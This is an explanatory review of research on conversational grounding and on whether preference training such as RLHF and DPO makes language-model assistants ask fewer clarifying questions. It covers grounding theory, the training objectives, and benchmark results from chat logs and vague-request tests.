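# Does Preference Training Make Language Models Ask Less? Grounding, Clarification and the Proposed Remedies

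## What are grounding and preference training?

When two people talk, each keeps checking that the other has understood. They nod, say "right", repeat a phone number back, or ask which Tuesday the other means. Psychologists and linguists call this grounding. It builds common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the speakers share and take each other to share. Assistants based on large language models, such as ChatGPT, have tended to skip this checking. Given a vague request, they pick one interpretation and answer at length. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people in the same conversations and found that the models of that year were far less likely to check.

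Several researchers, including Shaikh and colleagues, partly blame preference training for language models not asking questions. In this stage of training, a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better of two candidate replies to the same message. Training then makes replies like the winner more probable. The best-known forms are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO (direct preference optimisation). Whether preference training teaches models not to ask depends on what counts as asking and on what exactly the training optimises.

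### How conversation builds common ground

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that uttering the right sentence at the right time is not enough to add its content to the common ground. Most theories of discourse in the 1980s assumed that it was, perhaps with the proviso that nobody signals trouble. Clark and Schaefer worked from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of casual British conversations that researchers had taped in secret. In one of them, a man wants to know how much time off Norman has. He says "how much does Norman get off", his partner says "pardon", he repeats it, and the partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man worded his question properly the first time, but he did not succeed in asking it until he repeated it.

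In Clark and Schaefer's account, a contribution to a conversation takes two people and has two phases. In the presentation phase, one speaker puts an utterance forward. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. The phases end when both believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the evidence can be continued attention, starting a relevant next turn, an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", a paraphrase, or a word-for-word repetition. Acceptances are utterances too, so they also need accepting, but each one calls for weaker evidence than the last, and the sequence soon ends.

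One kind of evidence on that scale, a relevant next turn, matters a great deal for language models. When someone asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and hears "about a hundred miles", the answer shows that the partner heard the words, took them as a question, and took the question to be about distance. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already described this as the normal procedure when people refer to things. The addressee accepts a description by letting the next contribution begin. So an assistant that answers straight away is accepting the request in the normal way. If it has misunderstood the request, the first evidence is the answer itself, and the user has to spot the mistake, which is easy with a distance in miles and much harder with two pages of plausible advice.

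Checking also takes effort. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain that the criterion changes with the purpose of the conversation, and the effort needed to meet it changes with the medium. Callers to British directory enquiries read the number back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit makes it useless. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the addressee has to receive and understand it. Both share the effort of starting up, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, pointing at or showing things, faults and repairs. Their principle of least collaborative effort is that people try to minimize the total work both parties do, from the first presentation to the final acceptance. A quick question can save effort overall if it prevents a long misunderstanding. But every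 extra turn adds effort, and where changing speakers is laborious, as in typed exchanges, people try to do more within each turn. That would give a typing assistant some excuse for guessing, though the human conversations that Shaikh and colleagues used for comparison were also typed.

Davies (2006) coded the effort that people put into their utterances in dialogue and found more support for the view that each speaker tries to spare their own effort than for the view that speakers minimise their joint effort. If that is right, a user might resent a question even when answering it would save both sides work. The tension between understanding and effort is still part of the standard account. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, a summer-school course by Jokinen and Traum (2026), presents grounding as a trade-off between reaching as much mutual understanding as possible and using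 as little effort as possible to get there.

The word has other uses, which cause confusion. Much current writing about AI uses "grounding" for tying a model's statements to source documents or databases, so that it invents less. Jokinen and Traum call this knowledge grounding, and their examples include retrieval from PDF files and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) distinguishes another sense, perceptual grounding, which links words to what a system can see or touch. The dispute over preference training is about neither sense, and an assistant can cite reliable sources while misunderstanding what the user asked.

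### Acknowledging, asking, checking and repairing

Traum and Hinkelman (1992), in *Conversation Acts in Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue*, turned the theory into something a computer could track. They studied dialogues in which one person plans freight-train movements with another who plays a computer system, and they sorted the talk into seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgment, and cancel. A request, such as to ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m., is only an attempt until the other person grounds it. They also distinguished understanding from agreeing, which ordinary usage blurs. In their humorous example, an interviewer asks a rock star whether his notorious exploits helped his career. He begins "Yes. No. No, Bill", and the "yes" means only that he has understood the question.

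Work on language models mostly uses a coarser set of acts. An **acknowledgment** only signals understanding. In one London-Lund conversation, a speaker asks "are you going to America", hears "yes", says "m", and goes on to talk about his own attempt to get there. With a **clarification question**, the listener finds out what the other person meant before acting on it. When one speaker asks what to do about "this boy", the other says "Duveen?", gets an "m", and only then proposes writing a letter. An **understanding check** restates or tests an understanding so that the other person can correct it. One speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats "F six two", and the first confirms with "yes".

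A **repair** corrects a misunderstanding that has already occurred. Another speaker in the corpus asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. He replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". A **follow-up question** asks for more about the last message, which the speaker takes as understood. In Shaikh and colleagues' example from an online support conversation, a person explains that friends at work are upset because she is leaving for another job, and the supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?"

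Types of grounding act can overlap. Someone who says "Duveen?" is asking which boy is meant and checking a guess at the same time. Shaikh and colleagues count restating and paraphrasing as kinds of clarification, while Traum and Hinkelman count a paraphrase as an acknowledgment. Shaikh and colleagues also don't measure repairs by the model. Two papers that report a rate of "grounding acts" may therefore be counting rather different things.

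The distinction between clarifications and follow-ups matters most, because a model could end every reply with a follow-up and never check what the user wanted. Benotti and Blackburn distinguish them with what later work calls the "O.K." test. The test comes from a 2003 proposal by the dialogue researcher Gabsdil that a clarification request sounds wrong after an explicit acknowledgment. If Lara says there are only two people in the class, Matthew can reply "Two people?", but "Ok, two people?" sounds odd, so his question is a clarification. If a sergeant reports an accident, the lieutenant can reply "Who is hurt?", and "Ok. Who is hurt?" sounds equally natural, so that question is a follow-up.

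Benotti and Blackburn fix a flaw in the simple test. "O.K." can mean that I'm listening, that I heard the words, that I know which thing you mean, or that I have done what you asked. A clarification can therefore follow it naturally, as when a person following directions says "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" Benotti and Blackburn replace the bare "O.K." with evidence of success at the highest level, the completed action. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table for Friday. "O.K. Which Friday?" sounds fine, so the simple test would miss this clarification. "I've booked it. Which Friday?" is absurd, so the revised test catches it. "I've booked it. Do you need a taxi?" makes sense, so that question is a follow-up. Benotti and Blackburn also warn against counting question marks, because corpus studies indicate that clarification requests most often take the form of statements.

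### From raw text to preferences

Training an assistant starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. The pretrained model can continue a document but has no particular habit of being helpful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good examples of the job, such as well-written replies to user messages. They then have the fine-tuned model write two replies to each of a set of prompts and ask labellers which they prefer.

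Turning such choices into a training signal takes a theory of how preferences arise. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every reply has a hidden score and that higher-scoring replies win more often:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which in a dialogue means the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two candidate replies, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The formula is equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring reply has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

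RLHF fits a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to the labellers' choices. The subscript $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and fitting means finding the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Then it trains the language model to write replies that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

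Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with parameters $\theta$, gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over replies the model generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own replies, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards replies on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or narrow its output to a handful of high-scoring replies. Because generating text involves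 a series of discrete choices, ordinary gradient methods can't optimise this objective directly, so developers have generally used a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

The best possible solution to this problem has a compact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. As a result, a 60–40 split among labellers need not produce a similar split in the model's behaviour. In a toy example, a prompt has only two possible replies, a question and a direct answer, and the reference model asks the question 20% of the time. Labellers prefer the answer in 60% of comparisons, which makes its reward about 0.4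 higher. The ideal model then asks the question 14% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 10% with $\beta = 0.5$, and less than 0.5% with $\beta = 0.1$.

DPO reaches for the same solution without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the compact form runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that involves only language models:

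$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $s_\theta(x,y)$ is short for $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the reward that the language model's own probabilities imply for a reply. $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of labelled comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages over it. The reply that won is $y_w$, the reply that lost is $y_l$, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses the preference data to train a reward model, which it then uses to train the language model, while DPO trains the language model on the data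 directly. In practice the two methods can produce different models, but they share an objective, so if the comparisons favour replies without questions, the language model should learn that preference under either method.

### The causal claim

None of these formulas includes the user's next message. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the conversation so far and one reply to it. This is mostly fine for an answer, because its value is already in the text. A clarification question becomes useful later, when the user's reply tells the model what they meant and it can do the job properly. The labeller has to estimate that value in advance. Bradley–Terry allows a far-sighted labeller to give a good question a high score, so any fault lies in what labellers see and how they judge it.

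Shaikh and colleagues suspect that preference data discourages models from asking questions. Labellers without special expertise can agree on whether a reply in a single exchange is accurate, relevant and clear, and those standards favour replies that address the prompt immediately. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset they examined, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

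The causal claim is that preference training makes models ask less because raters compare single replies without seeing where each would lead. A question looks incomplete next to a reply that already delivers something, so raters reject it more often than they choose it. Optimising a model on those judgments would then lower the probability that it asks.

This claim compares a model after preference training with the same model before it. Showing that a model asks less than a human would isn't enough to establish it, because the SFT model may have been just as reluctant to ask. Training experiments are needed to tell whether preference training made the difference. The claim applies most directly to clarification and follow-up questions. It also applies to bare acknowledgments, since "I see" is no more complete a reply than "which one?" But a model can put an acknowledgment before a full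 answer, so acknowledgments could survive training that eliminates questions. The claim doesn't address whether the lost questions were worth asking. Raters are right to mark down a question about a request that was already clear.

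## How often do assistants check that they have understood the user?

The claim that preference training suppresses questions starts from the observation that assistants rarely ask them. Researchers have checked this observation in logs of real conversations and in tests that give a model an incomplete request. Logs show ordinary use, but nobody can be sure which requests called for a question. In tests, researchers know what is missing because they removed it, but this makes the requests partly artificial.

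### What happens in chat logs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs from three sources. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that users of OpenAI's models agreed to share in return for free access. The researchers kept one English, non-toxic conversation per user, which left 55,344. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service, also ran on OpenAI models and supplied 13,100 conversations. The 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ were between pairs of crowd workers. One played a user with a task, such as booking a hotel, and the other played the assistant, so the dialogues show how a person behaves in the assistant's place.

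Shaikh and colleagues sorted the turns into three groups of acts. Advancing acts (relevant next turns, acknowledgments and follow-ups) carry the conversation forward as if both sides understand each other. Disambiguating acts lower the risk of a misunderstanding that nobody has yet confirmed. They include clarifications and over-responses, which contain more than the other party reasonably asked for. An assistant told to "Write a story" over-responds if it supplies both a plan and a story, because it covers two readings of the request without finding out which one the user meant. Addressing acts deal with a failure that has already come to light. They include repairs; reformulations, in which the user rewords the same message; and restarts, in which the user abandons the session and gives the same instruction in a new one within 30 minutes.

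GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the conversations using a prompt with definitions and examples. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations by hand, 108 messages in all. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After discussing the cases and labelling again, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Against their final labels, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect. The score for clarifications was 0.67, but the sample contained only seven of them, which is weak evidence that the model can measure something so rare. If it wrongly marked one turn in fifty as a clarification, the measured rate would be 2% even where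 nobody had clarified anything.

Shaikh and colleagues found that AI assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the assistants did. Instead of asking, the assistants gave more than the user had requested in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people who played assistants in MultiWOZ. The models also produced too many acknowledgments, for instance by repeating the request back before carrying it out, and Shaikh and colleagues worry that these gave users a false sense of being understood.

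### Would a person have asked more?

The paper's main finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Both ratios compare assistants with users, who have a different role. For example, a user's follow-up in this taxonomy can be a request such as "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant would not be expected to make. The human assistants in MultiWOZ are a fairer comparison, and they also clarified in only 2% of their turns. These logs therefore show no gap in clarification between models and people in the same role.

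They do show a gap on follow-ups, because MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Part of that gap may be clarification under another label. A booking clerk who asks "which part of town?" needs the answer before acting, so the question is a clarification by the definition used here. An annotator could easily call it a follow-up, and the researchers had trouble with this boundary. Booking a hotel is also narrower than what people bring to ChatGPT, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult. The simulation in *Grounding Gaps* avoids this problem by using the same conversations for humans and models.

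What users did afterwards is better evidence that the AI assistants should have asked more. Repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of user turns with AI assistants, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports a separate count of WildChat user messages, in which 26.51% tried a request again with feedback on the reply and another 4.77% tried again without feedback. Not all of this is misunderstanding. People also try again when the model understood the request but wrote code that doesn't run, which no question at the start would have prevented.

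Problems also cluster within conversations. In WildChat the probability of an addressing act was 0.12 in the first turn and 0.30 in a turn that followed another addressing act. In Bing Chat it went from 0.08 to 0.32. Success clusters too. The probability of an advancing act rose from 0.32 to 0.47 in WildChat and from 0.23 to 0.44 in Bing Chat. Shaikh and colleagues take this to mean that an early misunderstanding makes later ones more likely, so an early question could prevent several. The numbers fit that account, but they would look much the same if some requests were beyond the model or some users were hard to please, because every turn of such a conversation is likely to go badly.

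### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues trained a forecaster to find out which requests call for a question. They took WildChat conversations and inserted a marker after each user message, recording which kind of act the same user's next message contained. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the marked conversations. Given a new message, the fine-tuned model assigns a probability to each marker, in effect predicting before any reply is written whether the user will run into trouble.

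This is hard to do, and the forecaster was only somewhat better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51. To build the benchmark, Rifts, the researchers kept only opening messages whose outcome the forecaster had predicted correctly, then took those with the most confident predictions in each category. After some filtering, 1,740 tasks remained.

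In the test, a model sees one opening message and writes one reply, which GPT-4o-mini labels. If the user is forecast to build on the reply, as with a request for a marketing agency heading, the model scores by asking a follow-up question. If the forecast is trouble or uncertainty, as with "Blackburn rovers vs West Bromwich albion prediction" or "What causes tailbone pain?", it scores by asking for clarification. For the remaining tasks, such as converting one programming data type to another, it scores by doing neither.

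The five OpenAI and Anthropic models on the list, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 24% and 27%. Picking at random among the three options would score 33%. A model that never asks anything would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 test tasks need no question. The tested models behaved much like such a model. On average, they were right on 96% of the tasks that needed no question and on 2% of the others.

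The "right" behaviour in Rifts comes from what one user did after one reply from an older OpenAI model, and nobody judged whether a question would have helped. It therefore doesn't follow that the assistants were wrong 98% of the time when a question was due. A user who asks for a longer heading might still have been annoyed if the assistant had asked about length first. Someone who wants to know what causes tailbone pain may well prefer a list of causes to a question about their own case.

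Shaikh and colleagues also used the forecaster to intervene. If it predicts trouble or uncertainty, the system adds an instruction to ask for clarification, and if it predicts that the user will build on the reply, the system adds an instruction to include a follow-up question. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%. The small model can ask when told to, but the gain in score is harder to interpret. The forecaster that triggers the instructions and the one that selected the test tasks were trained in the same way to predict the same thing, on different portions of WildChat, so their agreement accounts for part of the improvement. The test also ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether the conversation would have gone better.

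### Vague requests to newer models

VagueBench avoids having to guess which requests needed a question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, started from more than 100,000 messages that users of a commercial assistant had agreed to share for research. In their analysis of 5,000 real queries, more than half lacked critical information. They excluded such queries from the benchmark, kept 4,930 that a competent assistant could answer without asking anything, and made those vague under controlled conditions.

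Language models first listed the intents (tasks the user wants done) and details (constraints on how to do them) in each query. An average query had 1.4 intents and 4.6 details. A model then removed information to produce two versions. For example, if the query is "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", the intent-vague version hides the task but keeps the details ("Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications"), and the fully vague version drops the details as well ("Help me work on this article"). On average, intent-vague queries keep 77% of the original information and fully vague ones keep 19%. Zhang and colleagues then gave seven models 250 queries of each kind, with no instruction beyond "You are a helpful assistant."

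| Model | Asked on intent-vague queries (%) | Asked on fully vague queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Only GPT-5.4 asked much more often when more information was missing. Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on the complete queries, and it asked on 1.6% of them, about as often as when nearly everything was missing. Asking so rarely made its answers to vague queries worse. Zhang and colleagues scored each final answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the tasks and details in the original query, with a penalty for additions the user had not requested. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete queries, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones.

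These rates count only questions asked in place of an answer. If a model recommends three restaurants and ends with "do you have any other preferences?", the judge, itself a language model, records an answer. This rule is sensible for measuring clarification, since the model has already chosen an interpretation. But VagueBench therefore does not measure follow-up questions, and a model that answers provisionally and then checks gets no credit for checking.

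Two graduate students judged whether a clarifying question was warranted for 50 queries of each kind. They thought so for 96% and 98% of the intent-vague queries and all the fully vague ones. However, they could see the complete query, which made it easy to notice what was missing. A reader who saw only the version that asks for five bullet points on an article's economic implications would probably guess, correctly, that the user wants a summary. The result for fully vague queries is more convincing, because "Help me work on this article" gives a reader very little to guess from. The users' messages were in English and came from a single platform, and newer models have since succeeded the three commercial ones in the table. A prompt that merely permits questions raises the low rates of asking considerably.

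A looser count gives similar results. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a thousand factual questions, 575 of which have several legitimate readings. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film the user means. The study counted any reply that contained a clarifying question, even if it also gave an answer, and the highest rate on ambiguous questions was about 5%. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages reduced the rate further. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but many also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so these figures overstate how well they recognize ambiguity.

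Some kinds of missing information do lead models to ask or decline to answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed the subject from 142 factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of these prompts, with little difference between models. GPT-oss-120B did so on 31.7%, compared with 2.0% and 3.6% on the two kinds of VagueBench query. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Sadi and colleagues count refusals along with questions and used a different system prompt, which told the model to answer accurately and concisely. The requests also differ. The model can't identify "this chief", so it has no obvious answer to give, whereas a vague request for help with an article, or for Japanese food in Palo Alto,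 has a plausible generic answer, which models tend to give.

When the subject of the question was missing, the models still answered about two-thirds of the time. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, and they stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 5.7% of these answers. The two raters, who also wrote the study, at first marked many replies that only requested the missing information as incorrect answers, although their rubric put such replies in a separate category. The team found the mistake in an AI-assisted audit and recoded 247 replies.

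### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

Chat tests put the ambiguity in the first message, but a search agent, which looks things up over many steps before it answers, can also run into it halfway through. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 tasks, each a chain of lookups in which one result leads to the next. The researchers planted 463 ambiguities, about 2.2 per task, by replacing a distinguishing clue at some of the steps with a description that fits several candidates, or by making the clue refer to the wrong version, leave out a criterion or contain a factual error. At each step the agent can search, ask the user or answer. The user is played by another language model, which holds the missing clue and gives it when asked a suitable question.

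Given no hint that the tasks were ambiguous, the eleven models asked between 0.07 questions per task (Qwen3.6-Max) and 0.84 (ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro). Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.58 and GPT-5.4 0.51, though a content filter blocked GPT-5.4 on 37 tasks. These rates are much higher than on VagueBench, but even Doubao asked less than one question per task, though a task held more than two ambiguities. Doubao also had the highest share of correct final answers, at 43.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0% when the ambiguities were removed from the questions, so searching wasn't the main obstacle.

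Models that rarely ask may still ask well. When Qwen3.6-Max asked, it moved on to the next step successfully about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for MiniMax-M2.7, which asked nearly nine times as often. Tao and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned of possible ambiguity and encouraged questions. Across the ten models with usable results both with and without the prompt, it raised the average F1 score for asking at the right steps from 45.3% to 64.9%, but average accuracy on the whole task only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often and did slightly worse overall.

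Tao and colleagues found that, at ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed at once and 51.9% for agents that kept searching and then guessed. Tao and colleagues suspect that the persistent searchers had already seen several candidates but did not ask the user about them. The study's design partly explains the advantage of asking, because the simulated user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity. Real users may not know the answer, or may have stopped paying attention by then. Most of the tasks are also in Chinese.

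Assistants ask even less on longer research assignments. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search and read at length and then write a report with citations. They first collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and looked at what these users added when they rewrote a question after seeing the answer. Of the rewrites that added something, 45% supplied missing scope, such as a time period or a population, 37% supplied the right technical term, and 33% supplied a preference about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools.

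Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing, perhaps because the gaps that agents notice are the serious ones. The agents' sources still supported their claims about as well as before, but the reports answered a somewhat different question from the one the user had in mind, and a user would have to read the whole report to find that out.

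An assistant built for a single job can behave differently from a general-purpose one. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that turns healthcare professionals' questions into database queries. In dialogues with real users, the agent asked for clarification after 24.8% of questions that users worded themselves, but only 1.8% of fixed questions and 1.7% of questions the agent had suggested.

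## Does grounding fall as preference training proceeds?

VagueBench and the other tests of finished models can't show when in training the reluctance to ask began. The main experiment that measures a model repeatedly during training is in *Grounding Gaps*, which Shaikh and colleagues released in 2023 and published at NAACL in 2024. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning does not improve grounding and that preference training erodes it, but their tables support a narrower claim. After preference training, follow-up questions became rarer and the models' choices moved away from what people did in the same conversations. But one model gave acknowledgements more often afterwards, and clarification questions were too rare throughout to tell whether they rose or fell.

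### Writing the expert's next message

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections of typed English dialogue in which one participant has an expert role. In Emotional Support Conversations (ESConv), people who want help talk with crowd workers who had taken a tutorial in giving support. The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus contains one-to-one English lessons, and in Persuasion for Good one person tries to get another to donate to a charity. The researchers merged consecutive messages from the same person and cut each conversation to the median length of its collection, which was 22 messages for emotional support, 92 for teaching and 20 for persuasion.

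The simulation goes through a conversation one expert message at a time. The model receives the real conversation up to that message, along with a short instruction such as to play a therapist, and writes its own version. Its earlier versions are left out of the history, so each expert message has a generated counterpart with exactly the same history. The drawback is that the model's messages don't affect the rest of the conversation. If it gives advice too early, the help-seeker's next message is still a reply to what the human supporter wrote.

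GPT-4 then labelled each message, human or generated, as a clarification question, a follow-up question, an acknowledgment or none of these. If several labels applied, only the most relevant counted. Compared with hand labels by two of the researchers, GPT-4 reached an average F1 score of 0.89 on a test set of ten conversations per collection. It scored 0.75 on clarifications in ESConv, which matter most for the training experiments, and the ESConv test set contained only five clarifications.

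A message counts as an acknowledgment only if that is its sole purpose, so "I can understand why that would make you feel down" doesn't count if advice follows. This rule lowers the rate for models, which often open with a sympathetic sentence and then give advice. The wider definition that Shaikh and colleagues used for chat logs also counts partial repetition of the user's message, which may be why models seemed to acknowledge too much there.

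The setting also limits how far the results apply to ordinary assistants. Asking how someone feels about a new job is a supporter's job, while an assistant converting a spreadsheet may have nothing to ask. The experiment tested whether a model can talk like a counsellor, teacher or fundraiser, and the training experiments covered only the counsellor.

### Measuring how often and where

Shaikh and colleagues report two numbers for each act. The base rate is the percentage of messages that contain it. Cohen's kappa here measures whether the model uses the act in the same places as the human expert:

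$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each used the act at random at its own rate. Suppose there are 100 expert messages, and the human asks a follow-up question in 28 of them and the model in 12. Both ask in 6, only the human asks in 22, and only the model asks in 6. They agree on the other 72, so $p_o$ is 0.72. Most of this agreement would be expected by chance, because both usually don't ask. By chance they would both ask in $0.28 \times 0.12$, or 3.4%, of messages and both refrain in $0.72 \times 0.88$, or 63.4%. So $p_e$ is 0.667, and kappa is $(0.72 - 0.667)/(1 - 0.667)$, about 0.16.

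If only 3 of the model's 12 questions came where the human also asked one, kappa would be slightly below zero. If all 12 did, it would be 0.52, because the model would still have missed 16 places where the human asked. A model that asked a follow-up in every message would score zero. Kappa therefore penalizes asking too often, which a base rate would reward. But kappa falls both when a model asks in the wrong places and when it asks too seldom, and a single value doesn't distinguish the two.

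The rates help to tell these apart. If $h$ is the share of messages in which the human uses an act, $m$ the share in which the model does, and $b$ the share in which both do, the definition simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{2(b - hm)}{h + m - 2hm}$$

The paper gives $h$, $m$ and $\kappa$, which is enough to solve for $b$ and find how many of the model's questions fell where the human also asked. The result is approximate because it assumes that Shaikh and colleagues computed $\kappa$ over all the messages in a collection at once.

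### The gap in GPT-3.5

The first comparison used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Conversations | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 / human (%) | Acknowledgments: GPT-3.5 / human (%) | Clarifications: GPT-3.5 / human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.78 / 27.87 | 1.05 / 12.9 | 0 / 3.05 |
| Teaching | 11.56 / 12.04 | 5.68 / 16.59 | 0.57 / 3.77 |
| Persuasion | 1.66 / 8.18 | 1.8 / 6.11 | 0 / 0.28 |

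The paper's best-known figure is that model messages were 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain grounding acts. This is the mean of three drops reported in the text, 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgments and 84.8% for clarifications. The clarification figure comes from the teaching conversations alone. The table suggests smaller drops for the other two, about 48% for follow-ups and 76% for acknowledgments when averaged across the three collections. The gap also varies a lot. GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups nearly as often as human teachers but far less often than human supporters. The gap is large on any calculation, but 77.5% does not hold for language models in general.

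Agreement was also low. On ESConv, kappa was 0.12 for follow-ups, 0.03 for acknowledgments and 0 for clarifications, which GPT-3.5 never asked for in that dataset. To estimate how much agreement to expect, Shaikh and colleagues recruited people who said they worked as therapists or counsellors. Two of these people wrote the next message at each of 50 points in ESConv conversations. Kappa between the two was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications, though only 4 of the 100 messages were clarifications.

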